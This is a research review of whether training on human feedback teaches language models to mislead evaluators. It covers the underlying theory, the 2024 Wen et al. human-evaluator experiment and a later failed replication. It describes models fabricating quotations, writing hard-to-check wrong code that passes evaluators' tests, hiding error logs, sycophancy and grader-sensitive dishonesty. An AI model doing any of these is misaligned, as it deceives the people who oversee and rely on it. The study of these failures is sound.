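# Research on whether training on human feedback teaches language models to mislead their evaluators

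## Why approval-based training can favour misleading answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open question, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. OpenAI's InstructGPT established the usual method in 2022, and the models behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama were all trained with some version of it. People approve of answers that look right to them, and some of those answers are wrong. Researchers have therefore asked whether training on this approval merely leaves mistakes in place or favours the mistakes that people fail to notice.

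In 2017, OpenAI researchers described training a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using feedback from people who watched it on video. According to *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025), the evaluators sometimes believed the hand was grasping the ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, and gave positive feedback for the wrong behaviour. Experiments on this question in language models began in 2024, when Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported that RLHF had made people more likely to approve wrong answers. The mathematical arguments give reasons to expect such a result and help define what "mislead" could mean.

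### Three steps, three rewards

The standard recipe, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, starts by training a base model, which only continues text, to follow instructions. The next part uses people's ratings and has three steps.

1. Evaluators read pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. It gives every answer a score.
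3. The language model, or policy, produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher scores while keeping it close to where it began.

The Bradley–Terry model is the usual way to turn preferences into scores. It assumes that evaluators prefer answer A to answer B with probability σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where *r* is the score and σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)). If the scores are equal, evaluators pick each answer half the time. They pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time when the gap is 1, and about 95% of the time when it is 3.

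True reward, human approval and proxy reward can differ for the same output. Suppose a program crashes on empty input. Its true reward, meaning how well it does what the developer wants, is low. Human approval may still be high if the evaluators tried two ordinary inputs and saw the right output. The proxy reward is the number that training uses, here the reward model's score, and it could be high or low.

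Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without raising the true reward, and it can happen in two ways. In the first, the reward model overrates something people dislike, such as padding. Training then produces padded answers that score higher, but evaluators who read them reject them and are not misled. Misleading answers require the second way, in which the reward model predicts human approval quite accurately but the humans are mistaken.

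### Four readings of a rise in approved errors

If evaluators approve more wrong answers after training than before, the rise may be noise, because evaluators are inconsistent, training runs differ, and samples are finite. In that case, repeating the experiment with new evaluators and a new training run should not reproduce the rise, and the approved errors should have little in common.

Another possible explanation is selection. The model already made the error occasionally before training, evaluators liked it, and training made it frequent. Researchers can test this by sampling the original model many times on the same prompts. If the errors appear at a lower rate, and keeping only the best-scoring sample for each prompt raises their share about as much as training did, selection is enough to explain the change. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability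 Creation in Post-Training*, use the term "accessible support" for the behaviours that a model can produce within a practical budget. Some of these behaviours are so rare that a single sample almost never contains one, so when training makes one common, it is easy to mistake the change for a new ability.

Learned exploitation is a stronger claim: that training creates or strengthens a tendency to exploit the evaluator's weaknesses. One sign would be errors that do not appear even in very large samples from the original model. A better sign is behaviour that changes with the information the model has about who is grading and how. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They trained copies of a checkpoint on invented documents. In one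 version, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing the task. A late checkpoint broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time under the first version and 9% under the second. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Sensitivity to the grader therefore grew during training, which a fixed habit would not explain. The graders were automated, so the result does not carry over directly to human approval.

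The last reading is that the model intends to deceive, meaning that it gives a false answer because of the belief the answer will produce in the evaluator. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) use the analogy of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe it needs the toilet, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining when its owner clearly does not believe it, habit is the more likely explanation.

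In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) shows that a model can give deceptive answers without having a mechanism for deceiving anyone. The example is a machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to say that it did. A quarter of the time, it trades and denies it. Shkolnikov proposes comparing falsehoods that benefit the model, such as denying a real trade, with falsehoods that do not, such as confessing to an imaginary one. For RLHF that comparison is not quite enough, because approval training can produce the same asymmetry simply by rewarding the beneficial falsehoods. It would be more informative to change what the evaluator knows and check whether the model's answer changes too.

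### How optimisation amplifies an error the model already makes

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the mathematics of selection. Their subject is sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief, but most of the argument holds for any behaviour. They take the optimisation step in its ideal form, in which the policy maximises expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The best policy then has an exact formula:

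$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* an answer, *r* the reward, and *Z* the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. β is the optimisation pressure, and a larger β moves the policy further towards high-scoring answers. Under this formula, training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that depends on its score, then rescales the probabilities.

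Suppose that 20% of the base policy's answers to a prompt are wrong but persuasive and score 1, that the rest score 0, and that β is 2. The persuasive errors get a weight of 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48, and the other answers keep their weight of 0.8. The errors' share therefore rises from 20% to 1.48/2.28, or about 65%, and with β at 4 it would be 93%. Training has made the errors more common only by reweighting answers the base policy already gave. A score gap of 1 means that evaluators prefer the persuasive error in 73% of comparisons, so their preference need not be extreme to produce this shift.

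The general condition is a covariance. For any behaviour *g* (say, *g* = 1 if the answer is a persuasive error and 0 otherwise), Shapira and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left(g,\; e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

Training makes a behaviour more common on a prompt exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with e^(βr) among the base policy's answers to that prompt, where r is an answer's score and β is the strength of the training pressure. Under weak pressure, persuasive errors become more common if they score higher on average than the alternatives. Under strong pressure, a few wrong answers with exceptionally high scores can raise the error rate even if wrong answers score worse on average. For a yes-or-no behaviour with base probability *p*, the change is also proportional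 to *p*(1 − *p*), so a given amount of pressure has little effect on an error the model almost never makes.

The worked case is a harsh one, because no correct answer scores anything. In a milder case, 40% of base answers are correct and score 1, 20% are wrong but persuasive and also score 1, and 40% are wrong, unconvincing and score 0. With β at 2, correct answers rise from 40% to 61%, persuasive errors rise from 20% to 31%, and unconvincing errors fall from 40% to 8%. If evaluators approve only the answers that score 1, the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers that they approve) rises from 33% to 79%. Selection alone can therefore make the remaining errors much harder to spot even as the model becomes more accurate, which matters when interpreting any experiment that reports false positive rates.

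Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user's mistake and one that corrects it. If the average log-odds in such comparisons favour agreement, and the Bradley–Terry model fits the evaluators' preferences, the learned reward favours agreement too. They conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person may share the misconception.

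They also measured the gap. They took questions with known answers, added a user's mistaken belief, and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts and favoured the correcting answers on the rest. They then sampled *N* answers from an instruction-tuned model and kept the highest-scoring one. As *N* grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on those where it favoured correction, as the theory predicts. Because the model was explicitly instructed to write the agreeing answers, the 30–40% figure doesn't show how often a base policy would write them without being told to.

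A possible fix, based on the same mathematics, is to subtract from the reward a penalty for agreeing with a false belief, just large enough to stop such agreement from increasing. This requires a reliable way to detect the agreement during training. Such a detector might be possible to build for sycophancy, but for persuasive errors in general it would have to recognise the mistakes that evaluators miss.

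The formula treats every prompt separately, but a neural network shares its parameters across all prompts, which matters for selection and exploitation. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models on puzzles in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the player should switch to another. When switching was rare in the base model, most training runs learned it for all nine test rules or for none. In the runs that failed, reinforcement made switching even rarer. In one run that succeeded, the model never tried switching on one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. The models had at most 85 million parameters and the reward was accurate, so the results apply to persuasion only by analogy. But if a habit of hiding gaps behaved in the same way, approval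 on some prompts could spread it to others where the base model hardly ever showed it. Sampling the base model prompt by prompt would then make the behaviour look new, even though it came from selection.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Shapira and colleagues start from a bias in preferences, whereas *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers an evaluator with sound preferences but incomplete information, such as a user who sees a chatbot's summary but not the web pages behind it. In the paper's model, the policy observes the full state of the world, while the evaluator sees only observations, such as a log file. The evaluator forms a belief by assigning a probability to each sequence of events that could have produced the log, then compares logs by their expected value under that belief.

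Ordinary RLHF takes those comparisons at face value. With unlimited data it therefore settles on the policy that looks best to the evaluator, which need not be the policy that is best. Lang and colleagues measure the difference with two quantities. Overestimation error is the amount by which a sequence of events looks better than it is, and zero if it does not. Underestimation error is the same thing in the other direction. From these they define two failures, each relative to a reference policy:

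- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference policy, and looks better to the evaluator.
- Overjustification: the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy, and is worth less in truth. It pays too much to make a good impression.

The justification for the word "deceptive" comes from a 2024 survey by Park and colleagues, which defines deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The definition does not refer to what the system believes or intends.

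Their Theorem 4.5 covers cases where the policy RLHF selects is not truly optimal and the truly optimal policy is not among those RLHF rates highest. In these cases, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the optimal policy. This follows because how good a policy looks, minus how good it is, equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. The selected policy looks better than the optimal one but is worse, so this difference is larger for it. It must therefore have higher average overestimation, lower average underestimation or both.

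The theorem also depends on several strong assumptions. Observations must be deterministic, so that the same state always produces the same log. The evaluator must choose according to expected value under the belief (with some randomness), comparisons must be unlimited, and optimisation must be perfect. The evaluator must also not know which policy produced the log. Lang and colleagues note that an ideal reasoner who knew the policy would judge its average value correctly, which would remove the problem. Their model also leaves out systems that directly tell the evaluator how their own work went, which is a large part of what a chatbot does. Most importantly, the theorem classifies the failures that occur if RLHF fails, but does not predict how often it fails.

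Their main example shows when approval-based training favours misleading answers. An agent must install graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that depends on them. Installing the drivers earns 1 point. Trying to install CUDA adds 10 points if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages during the installation, and a failure hidden this way loses a further *r* points. A hidden failure leaves the same log as not trying to install CUDA, and an evaluator who sees that log assigns probability *h* to a hidden failure.

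Suppose the installation succeeds half the time and *r* is 1. A logged failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4, and the evaluator values it correctly. A hidden failure is worth −5, but the evaluator values it at 1 − 6*h*. At *h* = 0.5 that is −2, so a hidden failure looks better than a logged one. The three sensible policies compare as follows, averaged over success and failure.

| Policy after installing the drivers | True value | Apparent value, *h* = 0.5 | Apparent value, *h* = 0.9 |
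|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

The moderately suspicious evaluator trains an agent that hides errors, while the very suspicious one trains an agent that logs them, which is the right policy. The agent learns to log errors only when *h*, the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure, is above 5/(5 + *r*), which is 5/6 in this example. An evaluator who thinks a hidden failure is four times as likely as an innocent explanation has an *h* of only 4/5, and so still trains the agent to hide errors.

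However, more suspicion does not always solve the problem. If the installation succeeds only one time in ten, the best policy is to stop after installing the drivers. At *h* = 0.9, stopping looks very bad because it leaves a log that could also indicate a cover-up, so RLHF instead selects an open installation attempt that will probably fail, which is an example of overjustification. At *h* = 0.5, RLHF selects the hidden attempt. Whenever the chance of success is between zero and one third, no level of suspicion leads ordinary RLHF to the best policy.

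A companion example has the opposite problem. Installing the NumPy package produces no message on success, so an empty log could mean that the agent succeeded or that it never tried. If the evaluator assumes success, training can produce an agent that skips the installation and still gets credit for it, while a doubtful evaluator can end up with an agent that prints long, unwanted logs.

Ordinary RLHF ignores the evaluator's limited view, so one possible fix is to build that view into the reward learning. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. In four toy cases where ordinary RLHF chose a wrong policy, the corrected version found the optimal one in three. In the fourth, the CUDA case with even odds and *h* = 0.5, the agent still hid errors.

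Approval-based training can favour misleading answers because some information never reaches the feedback. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the evaluator's choices reveal only the average value of the two successes, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is. If the evaluator thinks they are equally likely, values of 10 and 10 fit the choices perfectly, but so do −90 for the honest success and 110 for the one with errors suppressed. A learner that infers the second pair would favour suppressing errors. Lang and colleagues call this range of equally good fits the ambiguity. It was absent in both NumPy cases but present in the other successful CUDA case, and they attribute that success to luck.

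Outside toy examples, nobody knows the evaluator's exact beliefs, and people do not assign probabilities to entire histories of a computer system. Lang and Forré therefore replace those histories with features, such as "the ball is in the hand" or "the proof is correct". This approach also covers an evaluator who sees everything but lacks the skill to judge it. The ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about the available observations are varied enough to span every combination of features that can occur. Whether this is true of any real group of evaluators is an open empirical question.

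### The size of the effect, and what the model represents

The economists Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers with several tasks shift their effort towards the ones that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies their framework to AI and concludes that reward hacking is a "structural inevitability" wherever the evaluation covers fewer dimensions than the true objective. Even if so, the distortion may be small, and it may take the form of tedious formatting rather than false claims.

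The size of the effect depends on how often the base model produces persuasive errors, how strongly real evaluators prefer them to the available correct answers, and how hard developers optimise. Shapira and colleagues assume a reward model with infinite data and an exact optimum, and they acknowledge that real reward models and optimisers could change the predicted effect. The covariance in their analysis can also be negative, in which case the same training makes the model more truthful. Only measurements on actual models can show whether this training makes them more or less truthful, and by how much.

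The proofs also do not establish that a model represents its answer as false. The agent in the CUDA example is the solution to a decision problem with seven states. It meets the definition of deceptive inflation but contains no representation of an evaluator. A language model that tells a customer that a failed booking went through might also lack such a representation, or it might have the error message in its context and contradict it.

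Distinguishing a misleading answer from a mistaken one requires evidence about what the model believes, and there is no agreed way to get that evidence. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of lie detection in language models, acknowledges that it is hard to say in general whether a model believes something, so it uses working criteria. One is that the context contains clear evidence for the fact, such as a tool result that states it. Another is that the model could not have done well on its training data without learning the fact. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) more directly compares a model's internal belief with what it asserts, before and after RLHF. If the belief stays the same while the assertions shift towards what people like to hear, the model has not simply become mistaken. The shift could still be a trained habit of sounding positive, and testing for that would require changing what the evaluator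 knows and seeing whether the assertions change.

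## The 2024 experiment with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect on real people. They trained language models with about 7 billion parameters each, which was small even in 2024. They then paid people to judge the models' answers from before and after training, and checked the judgements against known correct answers. People approved more of the trained models' answers, although these were barely more accurate than the earlier ones, and in one setup slightly less accurate.

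### Unintended and intended sophistry

Wen and colleagues looked for what they call U-Sophistry, for "unintended". This is when ordinary training makes a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right, though no rewards, data or prompts were designed to have that effect. I-Sophistry, for "intended", is misleading behaviour that researchers induce on purpose. Both names refer to the developers' intentions, and neither implies that the model means to deceive anyone.

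In most earlier work on misleading models, researchers made the models mislead on purpose. For the human part of their 2023 study of sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues told a model to deceive people. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues built "sleeper agents" by training models to write vulnerable code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Other models had exploited their rewards without anyone intending it, but people could easily see that the results were bad. For example, a model trained to score well on an automatic measure of summary quality wrote barely readable summaries.

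The difference mattered to Wen and colleagues for two reasons. First, sceptics of the earlier experiments could argue that models mislead people only when researchers train them to. Second, a method that detects induced deception might miss deception that arises by itself, so testing detectors only on induced cases could give false confidence.

### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, or a little under 4,000 words. Each question has four options, but Wen and colleagues kept only the correct one and the most popular wrong one. The model had to choose an option and argue for it. The programming task used APPS, a benchmark of algorithmic problems, and the model had to write a Python program to solve each one. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

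The base models were Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming. Wen and colleagues first fine-tuned them on examples of the task, 531 for reading and 2,148 for programming, which produced the "initial" models in the comparison. They then trained these models further with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using three different proxy rewards:

- Reading, task-specific reward: the score of a reward model that imitates human judgements of answers and arguments. The 8,525 training examples came from an earlier study whose evaluators had no time limit.
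- Reading, general reward: the score of a reward model that predicts human preferences, based on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.
- Programming reward: 1 if the program passes the two simplest benchmark tests for the problem, and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests are those that the most sample programs from the initial model passed.

Wen and colleagues did not have enough human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so the programming reward uses none. In a pilot study, their evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the reward was designed to imitate this way of checking. The reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). True correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49. The programming setup is therefore not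 strictly RLHF, but it tests what happens when training rewards any program that passes a shortcut people commonly use to check code.

### How people judged the answers

Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers for the reading task through the freelance site Upwork. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students. For the programming task, they hired 10 university students with Python experience. A ten-item trial had eliminated 10 of the 45 reading candidates and 10 of the 20 programming candidates, including people who agreed blindly with the model and people whose verdicts seemed to come from ChatGPT. The remaining evaluators were probably more careful than typical paid raters.

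Evaluators on the reading task were given the passage and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. Few people can read a 4,000-word passage in that time, so they had to rely on the argument or search the passage for the argument's quotations. Evaluators on the programming task had ten minutes and could run the program on inputs of their own. No evaluator saw the same question twice or knew which model had produced the answer.

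Evaluators gave their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Anything above 50% counted as approval, so "unsure" counted as a rejection. A correct verdict on a reading question paid $3 and any other $1.50. The programming payments also depended on confidence:

| Programming verdict | Payment |
|---|---|
| Right, 100% confident | $9 |
| Right, 75% confident | $4 |
| Unsure | $2 |
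| Wrong, 75% confident | $2 |
| Wrong, 100% confident | $1 |

A programmer with no idea whether the code worked could expect $5 from a fully confident guess, but only $2 from answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn that the confidence figures are not true probabilities. The payments were the same for both models, so payments alone cannot explain a difference between the models.

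Each comparison used 250 questions: about 100 that both models got right, about 100 that both got wrong, and 50 that only one got right. Wen and colleagues then reweighted the judgements to reflect how often each case occurs. They calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both models got wrong. Otherwise, a trained model that had learned to solve the easy questions would be wrong only on hard ones, where people might miss errors anyway. In the reading task, which has only two options, this restriction also means that both models gave the same wrong answer and only their arguments differed.

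### The results

| Setup | Change in approval | Evaluation error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluation error rate is the share of verdicts in which the evaluator approved a wrong output or rejected a correct one. In the first setup it ended above 50%, which is worse than random guessing.

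The abstract gives the increases in the false positive rate as "24.1%" and "18.3%", but these are percentage points. The rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% for reading with the task-specific reward, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programming. In relative terms, evaluators became about 60% more likely to approve a wrong output in either setup.

In the general-reward setup, correctness fell by 1.8 points, and nearly all of the rise in approval went to wrong answers. The share of outputs that are both wrong and approved equals half of (approval + evaluators' error rate − correctness), so it rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8)/2 = 9.3 points. Right answers account for only the remaining 0.1 points of the rise in approval. If correctness stayed about the same in programming, nearly all of the new approvals there went to wrong programs too. Under the same assumption, the task-specific reward raised approvals of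 wrong answers by about 11 points and lowered approvals of right answers by about 5, so training in that setup did not simply make every argument more persuasive.

On the reading task, the models were hardly better than chance. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later critique by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll in ICLR Blogposts, reports that with the general reward, about 52% of answers were correct before training and 50% after. It attributes this to the training code, which had cut passages too short to contain the answer. A model that can only guess which option is right can still raise its reward by arguing better.

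Wen and colleagues also checked whether a few gullible evaluators had produced the result. On the reading task, the error rate rose for 71% of evaluators when the model was trained with a task-specific reward and for 76% when it was trained with a general one. On the programming task, it rose for 90%. Paired t-tests on the evaluators' individual changes gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The programming result is the weakest because it comes from ten evaluators. The tests make it unlikely that the result was due to chance in who was recruited, but they account only for variation between evaluators, so they don't show whether another training run would have the same effect.

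Evaluators do not seem to have put less effort into judging the trained models. In programming, they spent slightly longer on those models' outputs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. In reading, they used the full three minutes for both models, so the time spent did not fall, but the limit would have hidden any wish to spend longer.

### What the approved errors looked like

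One reading question was about how the Martians in a story differ from humans on Earth. Both models wrongly chose the option that the Martians are much dirtier. The correct option was that they value possessions more. The initial model supported its choice with quotations about guttural speech and a lack of interest in recreation, and an evaluator rejected the answer for insufficient evidence. The trained model quoted a character who apologises for missing a bath and being a little smelly, and a description of an apartment that looks ransacked, which an evaluator found convincing.

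Wen and colleagues classify the evidence in both answers as fabricated. The trained model also attributes the remark about the bath to one of the Earthmen, which weakens its argument in a way an evaluator could have noticed without opening the passage. In other cases, the trained model quoted real sentences out of context, or consistently defended one option where the initial model had shifted to supporting the other.

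Both the initial model and the RLHF-trained model made up evidence, so RLHF did not create this behavior. RLHF made the fabrications more relevant and coherent, but it might have done so only by favoring the more convincing fabrications that the initial model could already produce. Wen and colleagues did not test this by sampling the initial model repeatedly.

In one programming example, the program receives a list of 1s and −1s and a series of queries. Each query names a stretch of the list, and the program must say whether the list could be rearranged so that the stretch adds up to zero. A correct solution only has to check that the stretch has an even length and that the list contains enough of each number to fill half of it. The initial model put its faulty rule in a short function called `check`, where evaluators could easily spot the mistake, and its program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's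 tests. The trained model wrote a long, convoluted set of loops that passed only 26.8% of those tests but every test that the evaluators wrote.

Wen and colleagues print both programs. The trained model's program sorts the queries by where they end and never restores the original order, so its answers can come out in the wrong order. This error is easy to miss in simple tests and cannot appear in a test with a single query. The program also adds up numbers in their given order, although the question is about rearrangements.

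Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict and exploit the tests people write. A simpler explanation is that training rewarded programs for passing simple tests, and the evaluators wrote simple tests. Among the wrong programs, those from the trained model had fewer helper functions and more complex branching, which made it harder for evaluators to find errors by reading. The reward explains this less directly, because it took no account of readability. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Avoiding these mistakes made its wrong programs harder to catch, but it is also better programming.

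### Would any explanation have the same effect?

An explanation can make people more likely to accept a wrong answer, even if the model's training has not changed. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high-school graduates an AI's answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong, and each group of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation. People accepted 54.2% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation and 58.0% when they saw one arguing that the answer was right. The rise is small for groups of that size, and the results include no significance test. Acceptance was about the same (54.0%) when people saw the model's reasoning trace, and lower (46.9%) when they saw arguments both for and against the answer.

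One-sided explanations also raised the acceptance of right answers, from 60.4% to 74.0%. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and the group with no explanation had the highest rate, at 47.3%. The study therefore gives only weak evidence that explanations mislead people on balance. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, both models supplied arguments, so the presence of an argument cannot explain why the false positive rate rose by about 24 points, whereas the arguments for the same wrong answers had become more convincing.

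### Training on the true reward

Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward, which they earned in reading only by choosing the right option and in programming only by passing all of the benchmark's tests. If correctness had not improved even with this reward, the training code might have been broken. If wrong answers had become just as convincing, the cause might have been reinforcement learning in general rather than flaws in the proxy reward.

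Correctness improved. On 160 of the original 250 questions, human approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the proxy rewards. Wen and colleagues conclude that the flawed proxy rewards had caused the models to exploit human weaknesses.

The reading result is less clear than it looks because the comparison changed both whether the reward tracked the truth and whether it depended on good arguments. The true reward depended only on the chosen option, so the model had no incentive to improve its arguments. Evaluators found the arguments unconvincing and often chose "unsure", which counted as a rejection. Programming gives a fairer test because both rewards were based on the program and differed only in how many tests it had to pass. In that task, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated when the model had trained on the full set of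 tests.

### A detector that found nothing

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A probing method that had detected a sleeper agent's flawed programs almost perfectly did little better than chance on the RLHF model, even after Wen and colleagues tried to improve it. They infer that unintended sophistry may differ inherently from induced sophistry. Another possible explanation is that the model did not represent its wrong answers as false, so its activations contained no such signal for the probe to detect.

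### Limits that the authors concede

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two kinds of task, reading long passages and algorithmic programming. They expect the result to extend to others, such as open-ended questions and everyday software engineering, because human judgement has weaknesses there too. They also did not compare evaluators of different ability, though experts might catch more of the errors and less skilled evaluators might miss more.

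Wen and colleagues describe the time limits of three and ten minutes as decent but not generous, and the experiment does not show how much of the effect would remain if evaluators had more time. Evaluators also gave only one verdict on each output. The researchers suggest that more detailed feedback might be harder to exploit, for instance if an evaluator could mark one quotation as unsupported instead of accepting or rejecting the whole argument.

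## The failed replication, the authors' reply and a later test on code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to extend the 2024 experiment by studying the same effect with feedback from an AI instead of people. They began by rerunning the published code for the reading task. With the general reward, they reproduced the simulated part of the result, in which the proxy reward rose during training while accuracy fell. But each of their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, on about 98% of questions. Wen and colleagues had not noticed that the starting checkpoint they released already answered B 88.5% of the time.

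If a model always answers B, its accuracy depends only on how often B is correct, not on the passage it has read. If the original trained model had the same habit, its small loss of accuracy may show only that training changed which letter it preferred. The habit would affect the false positive rates less, because Wen and colleagues calculated those only on questions where both models chose the same wrong option.

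### What the models could not see

The critics traced the problem to the training code. QuALITY passages average about 5,000 tokens, and the code kept roughly the first 482. Llama 2 accepts at most 4,096 tokens, so some cutting was unavoidable, but far less than this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll gave GPT-4o the full and cut versions of each passage and asked whether the cut one was enough to answer the question. GPT-4o judged it insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. These figures depend on one model's judgement, although GPT-4o did answer 95% and 92% of the questions correctly, respectively, from the full passages.

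A model that answered the remaining 13.6% of validation questions correctly and guessed on the rest would score about 57%. The critics conclude that the policy learned to be persuasive because it could not learn to be correct. That is slightly too strong, because correctness rose when Wen and colleagues trained on the true reward. If that run used the same cut passages, correctness could still have risen modestly, to about 57%, and hints in the opening lines or in the wording of the options could have added a little more. The true-reward run therefore shows that some improvement was possible, but not that the policy could have improved under a reward that ignored correctness.

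Both proxy reward models scored the policy's answers from the question, the two options and the argument, without the passage. The task-specific one was also trained without it. Even an excellent reward model could not have checked a quotation without the passage, so it could only favour arguments that sounded right.

The missing text also helps explain why both the initial and the trained model fabricated quotations, since a model that was given only a tenth of a story has few real sentences to quote.

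In the programming task, the experiment's code cut problem descriptions off at 384 tokens, which removed part of the text in 30–35% of cases, and limited the model's programs to the same length. The critics suggest that the limit on programs rewarded dense code, and that missing details may have pushed the model to write complicated programs to cover cases the description might have mentioned. This could explain why the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read. But the critics say they would be "somewhat surprised" if the cuts accounted for most of the programming effect. The reward came from running the programs on real tests, so it was not affected by a missing passage, as it was in the reading task. The critique therefore weakens the programming result less than the reading results.

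### Reruns with the full story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward and three changes. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, which accepts much longer texts. Finally, they rewrote the prompts so that the policy reasoned before answering, whereas the original policy had answered first and then defended its choice. They also ran an ablation with the new model and prompts but without the full story.

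| Run | Policy model and prompts | Passage | Accuracy before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | Llama-2-7B, original prompts | Cut for the policy, absent for the reward model | About 52% → 50% |
| Full story | Llama-3.1-8B, new prompts | Complete for both | 49% → 72% |
| Ablation | Llama-3.1-8B, new prompts | Cut for the policy, absent for the reward model | Stayed near chance |

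When the reward model had access to the full story, proxy reward and accuracy rose together, and the trained model's answers became fairly evenly split between A and B. Comparison with the ablation shows that this access greatly changed what the model learned. With it, answering truthfully was an effective way to earn a high reward.

Conditions in the full-story run also made it easier for training to improve truthfulness. The policy started at chance even with access to the story, which the critics attributed to limited fine-tuning, so it had more easy accuracy to gain than a model that already answers most questions correctly. The new prompts also included the results of a quotation check, showing the reward model which quotations matched the story word for word, with a warning not to trust the others. Most reward models don't get this help. The rerun therefore added a safeguard against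 fabrication as well as repairing the original setup.

In their summary, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll write that the reward hacking in the simulation was "entirely due to" the missing text. Their ablation contradicts this, because accuracy did not fall as it had in the original when they removed the text again. The original fall must have depended at least partly on Llama 2 or the old prompts. They acknowledge that they did not separate these two factors, but argue that the original result is fragile either way, since a newer model or a modest change of prompt was enough to remove it. They had an academic computing budget, and each long-context run took eight A100 processors about three days.

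The ablation is also weaker evidence against the 2024 finding than it first appears. The critics counted a run as reward hacking only if the proxy reward rose and accuracy fell, but accuracy fell by only about two points in the original study. The important result in 2024 was that people approved more of the wrong answers. In the ablation, accuracy again stayed near chance and the reward model again had no access to the story, but nobody showed the resulting answers to people, so they might have been just as misleading as the original ones.

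The critics did not repeat the human study for any of their runs. They reason that a policy must exploit the reward model before it can exploit people, so a run without reward hacking should not produce misleading answers. But accuracy can rise while the remaining errors become more convincing, as in the milder of the earlier worked examples. The full-story model was still wrong 28% of the time, and its errors may have been easier or harder to catch than before.

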